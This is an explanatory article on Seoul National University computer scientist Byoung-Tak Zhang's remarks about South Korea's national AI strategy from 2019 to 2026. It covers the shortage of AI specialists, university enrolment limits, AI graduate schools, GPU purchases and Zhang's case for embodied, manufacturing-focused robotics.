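# Byoung-Tak Zhang on South Korea's National AI Strategy, Talent and Computing Power

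## Zhang's role and Korea's AI plans since 2019

Byoung-Tak Zhang (장병탁) is a South Korean computer scientist at Seoul National University (SNU) who works on machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and on robots that learn. Zhang was the first director of the university's Artificial Intelligence Institute (AIIS) and has commented on Korean AI policy since before December 2019, when President Moon Jae-in's government announced a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence. Most of the comments concern shortages of specialists and computing power, and what a country of South Korea's size can hope to achieve alongside the United States and China. Over the same period, three successive presidents made AI a national project, each with a new plan or committee.

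### Zhang and the AI institute

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree (1986) and a master's (1988) at Seoul National University (SNU) and a doctorate at the University of Bonn (1992), then spent three years at Germany's national research centre for information technology. Zhang has taught at SNU since 1997. These dates come from a CV in SNU's *바이오지능연구실 (Biointelligence Lab)*, which also lists visiting posts at MIT's AI laboratory and the Princeton Neuroscience Institute.

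Zhang's neuroscience work fits his goal of building machines that come to understand the world roughly as people do, by moving about in it. In Seoul National University's *Humans and AI Will Live and Evolve Together*, an undated interview from some time after ChatGPT's release, he called ChatGPT's abilities "on the level of playing with words" and argued that real understanding needs a body and senses. This approach is usually called embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot. Korean policy documents mostly call it "physical AI".

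AIIS opened in December 2019, the same month as the national strategy, though Zhang's CV dates the directorship from August. It is meant to bring together and support AI research that would otherwise go on separately in the university's departments. SNU AI Institute's *Core AI*, a page on its website, divides the institute's work into "Core AI", which covers methods and computing systems, and "X+AI", which covers their use in other subjects, including medicine, law, music and materials science.

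The university says AIIS has more than 300 full-time faculty from 62 departments and seven member companies under joint research agreements, and calls it the largest AI research institute in the country. The 300 are "joint researchers", professors from all over SNU who connect AI to their own fields, so the number is a better measure of how widely AI has spread through the university than of how many AI specialists work there. Zhang seems to have wanted that breadth. He told the university that two hours with a philosophy professor had sometimes settled a years-old question.

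Zhang no longer runs the institute. *서울대학교 AI최고경영자과정*, the SNU AI Institute's brochure for an executive course that began taking applications in December 2025, lists Lee Jae-wook (이재욱), another SNU computer scientist, as director and Zhang among the professors. The ZDNet Korea reporter 방 (2026), in *[포토] 서울대 AI연구원 '제 5회 회장배 골프대회' 개최*, still called Lee the director at the end of October 2026. The handover must have come after June 2023, when a newspaper interviewed Zhang as director.

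The institute's agenda changed less than its leadership. Its brochure says it aims for human-level rather than machine-level AI, and for AI that works in the real world rather than a virtual one. Zhang described their own research to the university's interviewer in almost the same words. This affects how to read Zhang's policy remarks, because a director who asks the state for more researchers and machines may be right, but is also asking on behalf of an institute that would receive some of them.

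There is no evidence that Zhang has sat on a government AI body, but close colleagues have. Under Moon, the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution handled most AI policy. Koo, in *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*, reported that the committee's co-chairs were the prime minister and Yoon Sung-ro, an SNU engineer who also lectures on the AIIS executive course. When President Yoon Suk Yeol set up a new AI committee in September 2024, Kim Sun of SNU took charge of its subcommittee on talent and infrastructure, the two subjects on which Zhang speaks most. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) names the vice chairman and the five subcommittee heads, and Zhang is not among them. It does not name the thirty private members, so he could be one of them.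 On present evidence, Zhang is best treated as an outside commentator who knows some of the insiders well.

### What Zhang has said, and in what form

Most of the record consists of short newspaper quotations, many of them in English translation and under another spelling of the name, Jang Byung-tak. In a June 2023 phone interview for Asia Economy's *Voices of AI Experts in Academia*, Zhang predicts that AI "might become a basic subject like Korean or Mathematics", but the headline, also in quotation marks, says more firmly that an era of AI textbooks "Is Coming". When an argument of Zhang's rests on a single translated sentence, it is therefore uncertain how strongly Zhang meant it and what reasons, if any, the reporter left out.

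A five-page article that Zhang wrote in English for *AI Magazine* does not have that problem. Zhang (2016) opened *Humans and Machines in the Evolution of AI in Korea* by saying that AI in Korea was "currently prospering". Companies were investing in deep learning (neural networks with many layers, which were behind most of the recent progress), and the science ministry had launched new funding programmes for AI and cognitive science. Zhang connected this money to two government slogans of the day, the "Creative Economy" and the "Software Centric Society", then noted that Korean AI research and industry had been through ups and downs, much like the field worldwide.

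Zhang's abstract describes the Korean downturns alongside those of other countries and does not blame the ministries for them. Still, the article came out in July 2016, when public enthusiasm was at its height, four months after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. In it, Zhang pointed out that enthusiasm had come and gone before. The "Creative Economy" ended within a year, along with Park Geun-hye's presidency, but funding for AI continued and grew.

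### The 2019 strategy

President Moon first outlined the strategy on 28 October 2019, in a speech to software developers. He conceded that Korea was not "the country with the best AI technology at present" and proposed to start from its strengths in manufacturing and semiconductors. The budget for data, networks and AI would rise by about half in 2020, to 1.7 trillion won. The full text followed in December, and the Government of the Republic of Korea's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is the official English version.

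It is a very broad document. The government grouped 100 tasks under nine strategies and three areas: an "AI ecosystem" of infrastructure, technology, regulation and start-ups; the use of AI in education, industry and public administration; and a "people-centered" part on jobs and ethics. It forecast an economic effect of up to 455 trillion won by 2030 and set targets for that year, of which these are the most concrete:

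| Measure | Level in 2019 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World rank in digital competitiveness (IMD, a Swiss business school) | 10th | 3rd |
| AI technology as a share of the US level | 82% | 95% |
| Kinds of data open on big-data platforms | 1,500 | 45,000 |
| World rank of the regulatory environment | 26th | top 5 |
| World rank in cyber safety (International Telecommunication Union) | 15th | top 3 |
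| World rank in life satisfaction (OECD) | 31st | top 5 |

The last row shows the strategy's ambition and also a weakness. Life satisfaction depends on so much besides AI that hitting or missing the target would not show whether the strategy had worked. The comparison with the United States is far more useful for judging Zhang's arguments, because it at least concerns AI itself.

The measures were more practical than the targets. The government would open all public data by 2021, except material such as personal information, and would give companies vouchers to buy AI services. It promised to move towards the rule "approve first, regulate later". It would also invest 393.9 billion won in an AI cluster in the south-western city of Gwangju, including a data centre due by 2024.

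The government's main instrument for providing computing power was the AI Hub, a public platform that offered data, software and processing time. In 2019 it served 200 organisations with 20 teraflops each (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). The plan for 2020 was to serve 800 organisations with between 10 and 40 teraflops each. These amounts are small by later standards. Developers train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The GPU that people in the Korean debate most often count is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and a single one exceeds 40 teraflops. The government set its allowances before anyone in Korea was planning to train a model on the scale of those behind ChatGPT, so it is a little unfair to criticise it for how small they were.

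To train more people in AI, the government built on its AI graduate schools, which are university programmes with dedicated state funding under a scheme that began in 2019. The president also promised to let universities open or enlarge degree courses in high-tech subjects. Korean universities need this permission because regulations limit how many students each university or department may admit.

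A search of the Korean press for Zhang's name together with the strategy and the year 2019 found no comment from Zhang. This is weak evidence that Zhang said nothing at the time, since Zhang had just taken over a new AI institute at the country's best-known university and reporters may well have asked. Still, Zhang's later remarks on universities, chips or foreign competition should not be read as a verdict on the 2019 strategy, because the plans had changed by the time Zhang made them.

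### From 2019 to the AI Action Plan

The biggest change was in the goal. In 2019 the government aimed for third place in one business school's ranking of digital competitiveness. By April 2024 it wanted Korea to be one of the world's three leading AI powers. Smart City Korea's *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’* (2024) describes the council of officials and companies that the government formed to pursue this aim. Yoon Suk Yeol repeated the aim that September at the first meeting of the presidential AI committee, held in the Seoul hotel where AlphaGo had played Lee Sedol, and announced a national AI computing centre. The new goal is harder to check than the old one. The United States and China hold the first two places on almost any measure, so in practice Korea is competing for third, and which country is third depends on the measure used.

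The goal remained after Yoon's presidency, but under President Lee Jae-myung a decree of 4 September 2025 replaced the committee with the National AI Strategy Committee, also chaired by the president. The law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compares the two. Membership rose from 45 to 50, with three vice chairs instead of one, and the private-sector vice chair became a full-time post. More importantly, the new committee can coordinate AI policy between ministries and check whether they have carried it out, whereas the firm saw its predecessor as closer to an advisory body. The leadership has been less stable. Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Yoon-Young Kim Appointed Member of National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberation Body* (2025) lists Im Mun-young as the full-time vice chair, but less than a year later Ha Jung-woo was speaking for the committee as vice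 chair.

The committee's main product so far is the AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, which it published with the science ministry in February 2026. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) contains 99 tasks, about as many as in 2019, and breaks them down into 326 recommendations to ministries. The science ministry leads on 121 of these recommendations. Each recommendation has a deadline, and most are tight, with 81 falling in the first quarter of 2026, which was half over when the plan appeared, and another 185 in the rest of that year. This makes it much easier to hold ministries to the plan than to a set of world rankings for 2030.

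Many of the recommendations are for a ministry to write another plan. The science ministry was to produce three by the middle of 2026, on using the state's new GPUs, on data centres and on upgrading networks. A ministry can meet such a deadline without any effect on researchers' work. Other commitments are harder to meet by writing a document, such as at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028 and first place in the world in physical AI by 2030.

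Ha seemed aware of the difficulty. At the committee's first anniversary in September 2026, Ha called the first year a time for laying foundations and promised results that citizens would notice in the second, starting with how taxes and petitions to public offices are handled. 박 (2026) reported these remarks in the Electronic Times article *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*.

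## The shortage of AI specialists and how to end it

Zhang argued briefly for training more AI specialists in the June 2023 phone interview, published in English by The Asia Business Daily as *An Era of Learning AI Textbooks Like Korean, English, and Math*. Zhang said that industry increasingly needs computer science and software graduates, but universities cannot produce more of them because of "institutional regulations such as enrollment limits". The Education Ministry therefore "needs to take extraordinary measures", Zhang said.

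Any of these steps could be wrong. Industry might need fewer graduates than Zhang thought, or different ones, and something other than the limits might be holding universities back. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the extra graduates would be good enough for the jobs and would stay in Korea to do them. In the printed version, Zhang gave no number of graduates and named no particular measure. The word "extraordinary" comes from an AI translation.

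The same article complains that SNU had opened AI courses to students of every subject but lacked teaching assistants to help them with the practical work. This seems to be the reporter's finding, since the article does not attribute it to Zhang. A university that cannot fully teach its present students may not be able to teach many more, even if the ministry allows it.

### AI as a subject for everyone

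Zhang spent most of the interview arguing that AI should become a basic school subject and a tool in every discipline. Zhang reasoned that AI research originally set out to build "machines like humans", so people who work on it need to know the humanities and social sciences as well as mathematics and science, and rote learning is no longer enough. Zhang also thought the "AI digital textbook" that the government was then promoting was too narrow, because it used AI only to match lessons to each pupil's level.

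This proposal would make just as much sense if there were no shortage of specialists. It may also compete with the first proposal for people who can teach AI.

In June 2020, Zhang had already asked for "government-level education" in AI for all fields, in an interview about jobs, which Lee Seungjin published as *Do Not Fear the AI Era*. Zhang expected AI to take over simple, repetitive work first, along with some expert work such as reading medical images. Most physical work would be unaffected for a long time because robots would develop more slowly. Zhang also expected new occupations to appear, as they did when cars put coachmen out of work, but did not think the transition would go smoothly by itself. Zhang wanted Korea to prepare for conflicts between employers and workers over AI with something like Germany's "Labor 4.0", a 2017 government white paper on how automation, digitalisation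 and an ageing population were changing work.

### The AI graduate schools

The government's best-known scheme for producing specialists is the AI graduate school. Universities compete for funding from the science ministry, and the winners set up master's and doctoral courses in AI, hire professors and find partner companies. Jun (2019) reported that 12 universities applied in the first round and three won: Korea University, Sungkyunkwan University and KAIST, which specialises in science and technology. KAIST promised to double its AI faculty from 10 to 20 by 2023, and Sungkyunkwan promised to work with 39 companies, including Samsung Electronics.

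Each of the three was almost certainly due to receive 9 billion won over five years, though Jun's article reads as if they would share that sum. Under the rules that Koo Eunmo described in *Fostering Digital New Deal Talent* in April 2021, a school receives 1 billion won in its first year and 2 billion in each later year, for a total of 9 billion after five years and a maximum of 19 billion after ten. Local governments sometimes add money. UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, expected about 2.7 billion won from its city.

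| Date | Universities that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | KAIST, Korea University, Sungkyunkwan | 3 |
| Later in 2019 | GIST, POSTECH | 5 |
| April 2020 | Yonsei, UNIST, Hanyang | 8 |
| April 2021 | SNU, Chung-Ang | 10 |
| August 2025 | none | 10 |
| 2030 (proposed) | 20 more | 30 |

Ryu's *President Moon* reports that the president gave a higher number in November 2020, when he said that Korea had 12 AI graduate schools. The difference probably comes from a second track for combining AI with other subjects, which Koo Chae-eun described in *Choi Ki-young* in February 2020. Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects 3 New AI Graduate Schools* reports that two months later the ministry chose four "convergence research centres" on this track, for subjects such as smart factories and logistics, which together with the eight schools make 12.

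The number of full schools then did not change for more than four years. In August 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the government was considering 30 by 2030, along with 15 universities for "AI transformation", or AX, the Korean shorthand for bringing AI into existing industries. The Asia Business Daily's report, *Paik Kyunghun Considers Establishing 15 AI Universities*, spells his name differently. The proposal came with no budget or list of universities.

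Seoul National University (SNU) was surprisingly late to start its interdisciplinary AI programme. Its *History & Vision* dates the first intake to the second semester of 2020, and government funding followed in April 2021. In return, SNU promised to have 80 graduate students and 36 full-time professors by 2025, and to work closely with AIIS, which Zhang directed at the time. Yet Zhang does not mention the AI graduate schools in either of his interviews, and no comment by him on them has turned up elsewhere. SNU also does not list him among the professors who run its programme.

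The schools do not do what Zhang asked for in 2023. They admit people who already have a first degree, so they can turn computer scientists into AI researchers but can do little to increase the number of computer scientists. They also belong to the science ministry, whereas Zhang appealed to the education ministry.

Moon Hyung-nam, a business professor at Sookmyung Women's University, argued in early 2020 that a government plan to train about 1,000 AI specialists was too small, when Japan was aiming for 250,000 a year. In The Asia Business Daily's *Can South Korea Become a Leading AI Nation*, Moon called for training 20,000 specialists a year for five years, plus a million ordinary users. Moon also wanted the courses to cover business, because engineers alone would not build an industry.

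By November President Moon had adopted a target of 100,000 too. But according to Koo Eunmo's breakdown the next spring, the AI graduate schools were to contribute only 1,820 master's and doctoral students by 2025, while a separate software programme was to contribute 25,000 people with bachelor's degrees. The number of highly trained specialists was not much higher than the 1,000 that the professor thought absurdly low.

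Yun Bo-seong and Jin Hoe-seung of the Software Policy Research Institute (2025) compare five countries' policies in *주요국 AI 인재 양성 및 유치 정책* and describe Japan's 250,000 as people who can apply AI. Japan's target for world-class specialists was about 2,000. Korea's 1,000 looks modest next to that, but not ridiculous. Most of the professor's 100,000 would have been closer to the people Zhang wanted to educate in other fields.

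### How many specialists Korea lacks

Zhang's first premise had plenty of support in 2023. The government-funded Software Policy Research Institute had forecast a shortage of 9,986 AI specialists by 2022, which Jang Sehee cited in *Vice Minister Ki Jae* in April 2020. In 2023 the labour ministry forecast that Korea would be short of 12,800 new AI workers by 2027. In the institute's survey of 2,354 AI companies about 2023, 81.9% said they had too few AI staff.

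All three figures indicate a shortage, which is some reason to believe it was real, but they are poor evidence of its size. A forecast of a shortage is the difference between two guesses, how many people companies will want and how many will be available, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal. Jang gives the total without the assumptions behind it. The survey records what employers think, and an employer who cannot find an engineer at the salary on offer will report a shortage that a higher salary might have ended.

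More recent evidence makes the premise harder to accept as Zhang put it. 장 (2026) reports in *AI가 일할수록 'AX 인재' 몸값 뛴다…왜?* that AI job advertisements in Korea rose 112% in five years. Companies want people who can build models, but increasingly they also want people who can assign work to several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and keep them under control. In *AI가 신입의 일을 가져간 자리, 대학은 무엇을 가르쳐야 하나*, published in October 2026 on the university news site Spotlight U, 이 (2026) reports that 94% of the fall in young people's jobs was in industries highly exposed to AI. Employers in those industries were asking beginners for the judgement and problem-solving they used to expect from experienced staff.

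Industries can be exposed to AI and shrink for other reasons, so the 94% does not prove that AI destroyed the jobs. But the two findings are compatible, because demand for people who are good with AI can grow while demand for beginners, including new graduates, falls. Zhang's call for more "computer science or software majors" was a reasonable description of the need in 2023, but by late 2026 a computing degree alone is a much less reliable way to meet it.

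### What enrolment limits explain

A comparison of SNU with Stanford offers good evidence that the limits mattered. *Readjustment of college departments is needed*, a spring 2023 Korea JoongAng Daily editorial available on Daum News, reports that Stanford's computer science intake rose from 141 to 745 students a year between 2008 and 2023, while SNU's rose from 55 to 80. Stanford lets undergraduates choose their subject after they arrive, so its figure shows student demand when places are not limited.

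The editorial gave two causes. A law against overcrowding around Seoul limits the total number of places at universities there. Universities could move places from unpopular subjects to computing without exceeding that limit, but the departments that would lose them resist, which is partly why SNU had been unable to enlarge computer engineering. The Education Ministry can raise the limit by decree, but it would have a much harder time making professors of other subjects give up students.

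Zhang's claim that numbers "cannot increase" was also too strong when he made it. Weeks earlier, the ministry had announced 1,829 more places in AI, semiconductors and other high-tech subjects, including 218 at SNU, the university's first increase since 1990. Zhang may have known about the increase and thought it too small, but the printed interview does not mention it.

The increase favoured universities outside the capital region, which received 77.4% of the places they had asked for, compared with 14.2% for universities within it, even though semiconductor departments outside the region had filled only 81.1% of their places in 2022. It would also come too late for the labour ministry's forecast, because students who entered four-year degrees in 2024 would not graduate until 2028.

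The limits at SNU have loosened slowly. The computer engineering department was to gain 21 places in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Building Infrastructure Comes First for Becoming a Top 3 AI Power*. If it still had 80 places, that would be an increase of about a quarter. But SNU officials said in July 2025 that roughly 600 of 3,700 students wanted to major in computing or a related field. SNU's president, Yoo Hong-lim, was asking the government for a new AI college, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Universities Seek Ha Jungwoo's AI Leadership*.

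Students had meanwhile got around the quotas by taking computing as a second major, and universities by founding near-identical programmes under different names. This let more people study AI than the official quotas suggest, but the new programmes scattered professors across overlapping departments. One university official suspected that some of the new departments existed mainly to attract government money. SNU later decided to merge its AI and data science programmes into one graduate school. In Maeil Business' *Korean universities race to build AI powerhouses as talent war intensifies*, a KAIST professor warned that reorganising departments mattered less than giving good students room for original research.

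Teaching is the more serious obstacle. SNU was short of classrooms and professors as well as student places, and its computer science department planned to move some teaching online from autumn 2025 because it did not have room for every student. The shortage of teaching assistants in 2023 was an early sign of this. (Universities also lack GPUs, which is a separate problem.) Removing the limits without hiring teachers would mostly produce larger classes, so Zhang's second premise is true but incomplete.

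### Whether specialists stay, and who they are

Korea already loses some of the people it trains. In *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future*, written for Seoul National University's Institute for Future Strategy, the sociologist Gi-Wook Shin notes that Korea had the fourth-largest outflow of AI talent among the 38 OECD countries and that 56 of the university's professors had moved abroad in four years. Shin also cites a Bank of Korea survey of 1,916 people who worked in Korea and had master's or doctoral degrees in science and engineering, 42.9% of whom were considering a job abroad within three years.

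The rank sounds worse than the underlying rate, which Yun and Jin cite as a net loss of 0.3 AI specialists per 100,000 in 2023. The Bank of Korea's question covered all of science and engineering, and many people who consider leaving never go. These points don't defeat the case for training more specialists, because most of them would presumably stay.

The averages don't show which specialists leave. Yun and Jin quote a company's complaint to the government that the best Korean specialists go to the United States and Canada and the next best to Naver and Kakao, the country's big internet firms, so even large manufacturers hardly ever see one. If that is roughly right, extra graduates would help the manufacturers more than they would help Korea compete at the frontier. The loss of professors matters most, because each departure makes it harder to teach a larger intake. Enrolment policy can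 do little to stop people leaving. In February 2025, Zhang proposed more investment and better rewards to address emigration.

Speakers at a National Assembly forum on 22 April 2026 also worried about the quality of AI talent, and thought the problem began long before university. Ye Young-jun of Gachon University said that pupils were avoiding mathematics and science from high school on, and that the most able were choosing medicine and law. Those who entered AI faced rigid universities, rules that made it hard for institutions to share courses or degrees, and research funding that favoured short, individual, competitive projects. Ye argued that each weakness made the next worse. The Asia Business Daily's *Shunning Science and Engineering While Aiming for AI Leadership?* also quotes Kim Ki-sik, president of the National Assembly Futures Institute, who called the number of highly skilled AI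 graduates "absolutely insufficient" and the loss of key people serious.

This is consistent with the queue for computing at SNU if many of the strongest pupils have already gone to medical school by the time the rest choose a major. More places in computing would then meet that demand without bringing those pupils back. The forum offered expert opinion, though, and no data on whether today's AI graduates are better or worse than earlier ones.

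### The education plan of November 2025

The Education Ministry eventually produced a plan on the scale that Zhang had asked for. Its "AI Talent Development Plan for All", which Choi (2025) reported in *South Korea to foster AI talent across all stages of life*, runs from primary school to the doctorate and has a budget of 1.4 trillion won (about $960 million). According to Choi, 900 billion won is for primary and middle schools and 500 billion for high schools. These two sums account for the whole budget, so either the universities' money is additional or the breakdown is wrong. The only separate university sum Choi gives is 30 billion won in 2026 for AI colleges and equipment at three regional national universities.

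The plan lets AI departments and graduate programmes admit more students, and relaxes the conditions for public universities that already have enough teaching staff. This is the closest the plan comes to Zhang's "extraordinary measures". The staffing condition makes sense given SNU's experience, though it does least for the universities with the worst shortage of teachers. A fast track will let outstanding students go from first year to doctorate in five and a half years instead of more than eight. To keep senior researchers, the government will consider letting some professors work past the retirement age of 65. That may help a little with teaching, but most of the people foreign employers want are younger.

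The ministry's plan is closer to Zhang's second idea. The ministry intends to make AI a core subject in the national school curriculum, raise the number of schools with extra AI and computing lessons from 730 to 2,000 by 2028, and offer AI education to adults and to students outside science and engineering. The government had already scrapped its plan for the AI textbooks that Zhang found too narrow. Choi's account doesn't mention humanities study for AI specialists, which Zhang recommends, and there is no sign that Zhang helped shape the plan.

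A year later there is little to judge it by. A student who began the fast track in March 2026 would not finish until 2031, and the visible results so far are mostly new courses. One is an AI bootcamp at the University of Seoul, part of an Education Ministry programme of practical courses lasting less than a year. The bootcamp will receive about 7.1 billion won over five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *University of Seoul Selected for Advanced Industry AI Talent Nurturing Bootcamp*. Such courses are far quicker than a degree, but they cannot replace the training Zhang was talking about.

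Expert opinion has since moved towards Zhang's broader proposal. In August 2026 the Software Policy Research Institute, which had forecast the shortage of 9,986 specialists, recommended that the government build AI skills into every degree instead of concentrating on the number of developers and researchers, as 김 (2026) reported in *AI 학과 늘리기만으론 부족…"모든 전공에 AI 역량 심어야"*. In November Lee Ji-hyung, who heads the council of AI graduate schools, told another ZDNet Korea reporter that Korea's advantage in physical AI would come from experience of using it in factories (김, 2026, *이지형 AI대학원협의회장 "AI 강국, 현장 경험 갖춘 인재가 만든다"*). His argument suits a country with many manufacturers and few of the world's top AI researchers.

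The plan leaves out only one of Zhang's requests altogether, his 2020 call for something like "Labor 4.0". It trains people to work with AI, but Choi describes no way to settle disputes between employers and workers over the introduction of AI. Zhang's request looks more urgent now than in 2020, because young people's jobs are disappearing mainly in the industries most exposed to AI.

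## Computing power and Korea's place beside the United States and China

Zhang called for better rewards for specialists on 5 February 2025 as part of a more hopeful argument that Seoul could become a world centre of AI. He was speaking at Seoul City Hall, where Mayor Oh Se-hoon had asked a group of experts for advice. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just surprised the industry with R1, a strong model it said it had trained on only about 2,000 GPUs. American companies had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Oh said South Korea "feels very small" in the contest between the United States and China.

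In Asia Business Daily's *Oh Se-hoon*, Zhang said Seoul already had "the potential and infrastructure" to be a global hub. He said investment, along with rewards that attracted good people, would set off a "virtuous cycle among technology, talent, and investment".

### The virtuous cycle

Zhang did not explain the cycle. Presumably, money for salaries and research brings good people to Seoul, they build better technology, and its success attracts investors, whose money pays for more people.

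The cycle is hardest to start because Seoul has to compete with employers abroad. The science ministry's *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan for expanding the country's computing power, puts the starting salary of an AI researcher with a doctorate at 414 million won at one Korean company and more than 1.2 billion won at two foreign ones. Researchers also need machines to work on, and investors who like the technology have to put money into Seoul when they could just as easily back an American company.

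The cycle isn't specific to Seoul, either. It describes Silicon Valley well too, and Silicon Valley started decades earlier, so Seoul could grow quickly and still fall further behind. The cycle can also run in reverse, because when good researchers leave, investors have less reason to come and other researchers have less reason to stay. Zhang may still have been right about what the city should do, but how far it would get depends on the amount of money, which he didn't specify.

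The mayor's answer was mostly about training. He repeated a plan to train 10,000 people a year, 4,000 through a city academy for young job-seekers and 6,000 through a programme with Seoul's universities. Zhang had talked about attracting good people, which is different and more expensive.

### What Zhang meant by infrastructure

Zhang's remark about infrastructure looks odd given what officials said that month. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told a National Assembly committee that the country had about 2,000 H100s in 2023, while Meta and Microsoft had 150,000 each, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe... Radical Support Needed"*. The ministry's plan of 20 February gave the exact number as 1,961 and called the country's computing resources far too small for developing high-performance models.

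The ministry illustrated the shortage with two training runs. A foreign company, evidently Meta, had used about 16,000 H100s for 54 days. A Korean company, evidently LG, had used 512 for 120 days to train a model about a thirteenth of the size. The foreign run used about 14 times as much computing, but the Korean run still needed the equivalent of a quarter of the country's 2023 stock for four months.

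Universities were worse off. KAIST had about 40 GPU servers for national projects, only two of them with H100s, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Even Those Are Secondhand" Only 2 Units at Korea's Top KAIST*. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University said researchers there joined a waiting list for the best chips.

Zhang probably meant Seoul's universities, companies, engineers and networks, which would be natural to praise to a mayor. He also uses "infrastructure" broadly in *한국형 제조특화 로봇이 美·中 패권 뚫을 무기...피지컬 GPT 선도해야*, an interview by 진 (2026), where he talks about Korea's "manufacturing infrastructure", meaning its factories and suppliers. On this reading, he and the ministry were describing different things and both could be right, but if he meant GPUs, he was wrong.

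A search of the Korean press turned up no statement by Zhang on GPU supply, the national computing centre or "sovereign AI" (AI that a country builds and controls itself). In the 2026 interview, he mentions GPUs only as one of three reasons neural networks succeeded when they did, along with internet data and deep learning.

The shortage still matters to his argument because access to good chips is one of the rewards that attract talented people. Choi Hong-seop, who runs the Korean company Maum AI, said the company had spent a year's revenue on 100 H100s, and that good researchers then joined to build their careers. A city that offered high salaries but made researchers wait for chips would probably lose some of the people it most wanted.

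### The GPUs Korea has bought

The government responded with several purchases and targets, which are easy to confuse because they count different things.

| Date | GPUs | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,961 | H100s in the whole country |
| February 2025 | 18,000 | Government target for mid-2026, including 8,000 in a new supercomputer |
| July 2025 | 13,000 | Government purchase, for 1.46 trillion won |
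| October 2025 | 260,000 | Supply agreement with Nvidia |
| February 2026 | 50,000 | Minimum the AI Action Plan promises by the end of 2028 |

The OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026) describes the July 2025 purchase, which the ministry divided among Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. The Nvidia agreement is far larger. Kim Ki-eung of KAIST wrote in *South Korea's 260,000 GPUs and vision for AI hub* that it would raise the country's total from roughly 65,000 GPUs to more than 300,000. His starting figure is much higher than the ministry's, probably because it is later and includes other chip models. A supply agreement is also weak evidence of how many GPUs are running or who can use them.

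The national AI computing centre was to be the permanent solution. The government planned to build it with private companies for 2 trillion won, with at least 15,000 H100-class GPUs, and wanted Korean-designed chips to make up half of its AI chips by 2030. Lim (2025) reported in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* that, as of February 2025, the centre was due to open in 2027. Until then, the cloud companies would have to supply the missing computing power.

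Moon Song-cheon, an emeritus professor at KAIST, had warned that by the time the state bought tens of thousands of GPUs, they would be considered outdated. The government partly avoided this by buying H200s and B200s, which are newer than the H100, but these will become outdated too. Access is a more lasting problem. Hyun-chul Kim, head of the Korea Artificial Intelligence Association, wrote that researchers receive shares of the three companies' data centres for at most 12 months per project, while businesses pay 5 to 10% of the market price. These terms are generous for a company training one model, but 12 months is too short for a doctoral student, who needs access for several years.

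It is less certain that more chips will produce better models. One Korean chief executive told the ministry in early 2025 that 10,000 GPUs, shared among ten companies, could produce ten DeepSeeks by the end of the year. That prediction assumed DeepSeek's own account of its chips was accurate. Choi Byung-ho pointed to a claim that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 H100s. If so, its success was much less encouraging for a country with few chips.

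The government has since paid for its own competition to develop Korean foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Ha Jung-woo, by then vice chair of the presidential AI committee, said in September 2026 that both rounds had been disappointing in some respects and that the evaluation method needed to improve. 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요"*, also quotes Ha as saying that Korea should export "intelligence" rather than just rent out data centres. To do so, Korea needs models and services that foreigners want to buy, as well as GPUs.

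### Why Zhang wants AI to have a body

Zhang's research offers a way to compete that does not depend on having the largest language model. In the undated interview with Seoul National University, he reasoned that a program can learn from text how people use the words "cup" and "bucket", but it has to see the objects to tell them apart. Zhang thought that understanding them, rather than just sorting pictures correctly, also required sound and other kinds of experience. A machine gets these through sensors and by acting on things, so it needs a body.

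Zhang also argued that AI would contribute far more to industry if it could do physical work. AI could already answer university entrance exam questions, he said, but it had difficulty making coffee or cleaning a room.

Zhang's practical argument doesn't depend on his philosophical one. A robot that assembles car parts reliably is worth money to a manufacturer whether or not it understands what a car is. This helps Zhang's case, because his claim about understanding is hard to test. If a model without a body describes a cup perfectly and predicts what will happen when someone drops it, Zhang can reply that the model still doesn't really understand the cup, but then it is unclear what evidence would settle the question.

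Zhang's assessment of AI's vision in the interview is now out of date. He called it "elementary" and said AI could not tell at a glance whether a conversation was an interview, a seminar or a discussion. That was reasonable soon after ChatGPT came out, but today's leading models take in images, sound and video, and would usually be able to tell these apart. They learned to do so without bodies, which is some evidence against Zhang's view that a body is necessary.

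His view had changed little by June 2026, when he told 진 that AI used text and a few photographs and left out the other senses. This understates what models can do with video and sound. It is closer to the truth about touch, force and temperature. Robots need data on these, but the internet has no supply of it comparable to its supply of text.

### Robots as Korea's route

The June 2026 interview also contains Zhang's fullest account of how Korea should compete. He said the United States is using its capital to try to monopolise the "platform", the general AI model that would run everyone's robots, while China is trying to control the supply chain with large numbers of cheap machines. Zhang said Korea should compete with humanoid robots that specialise in manufacturing, which it can develop with the help of its factories. He wanted Korea's chip, battery and display industries to work closely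 together, and suggested that Samsung Electronics and Hyundai Motor act as "robot foundries", building robots that start-ups design.

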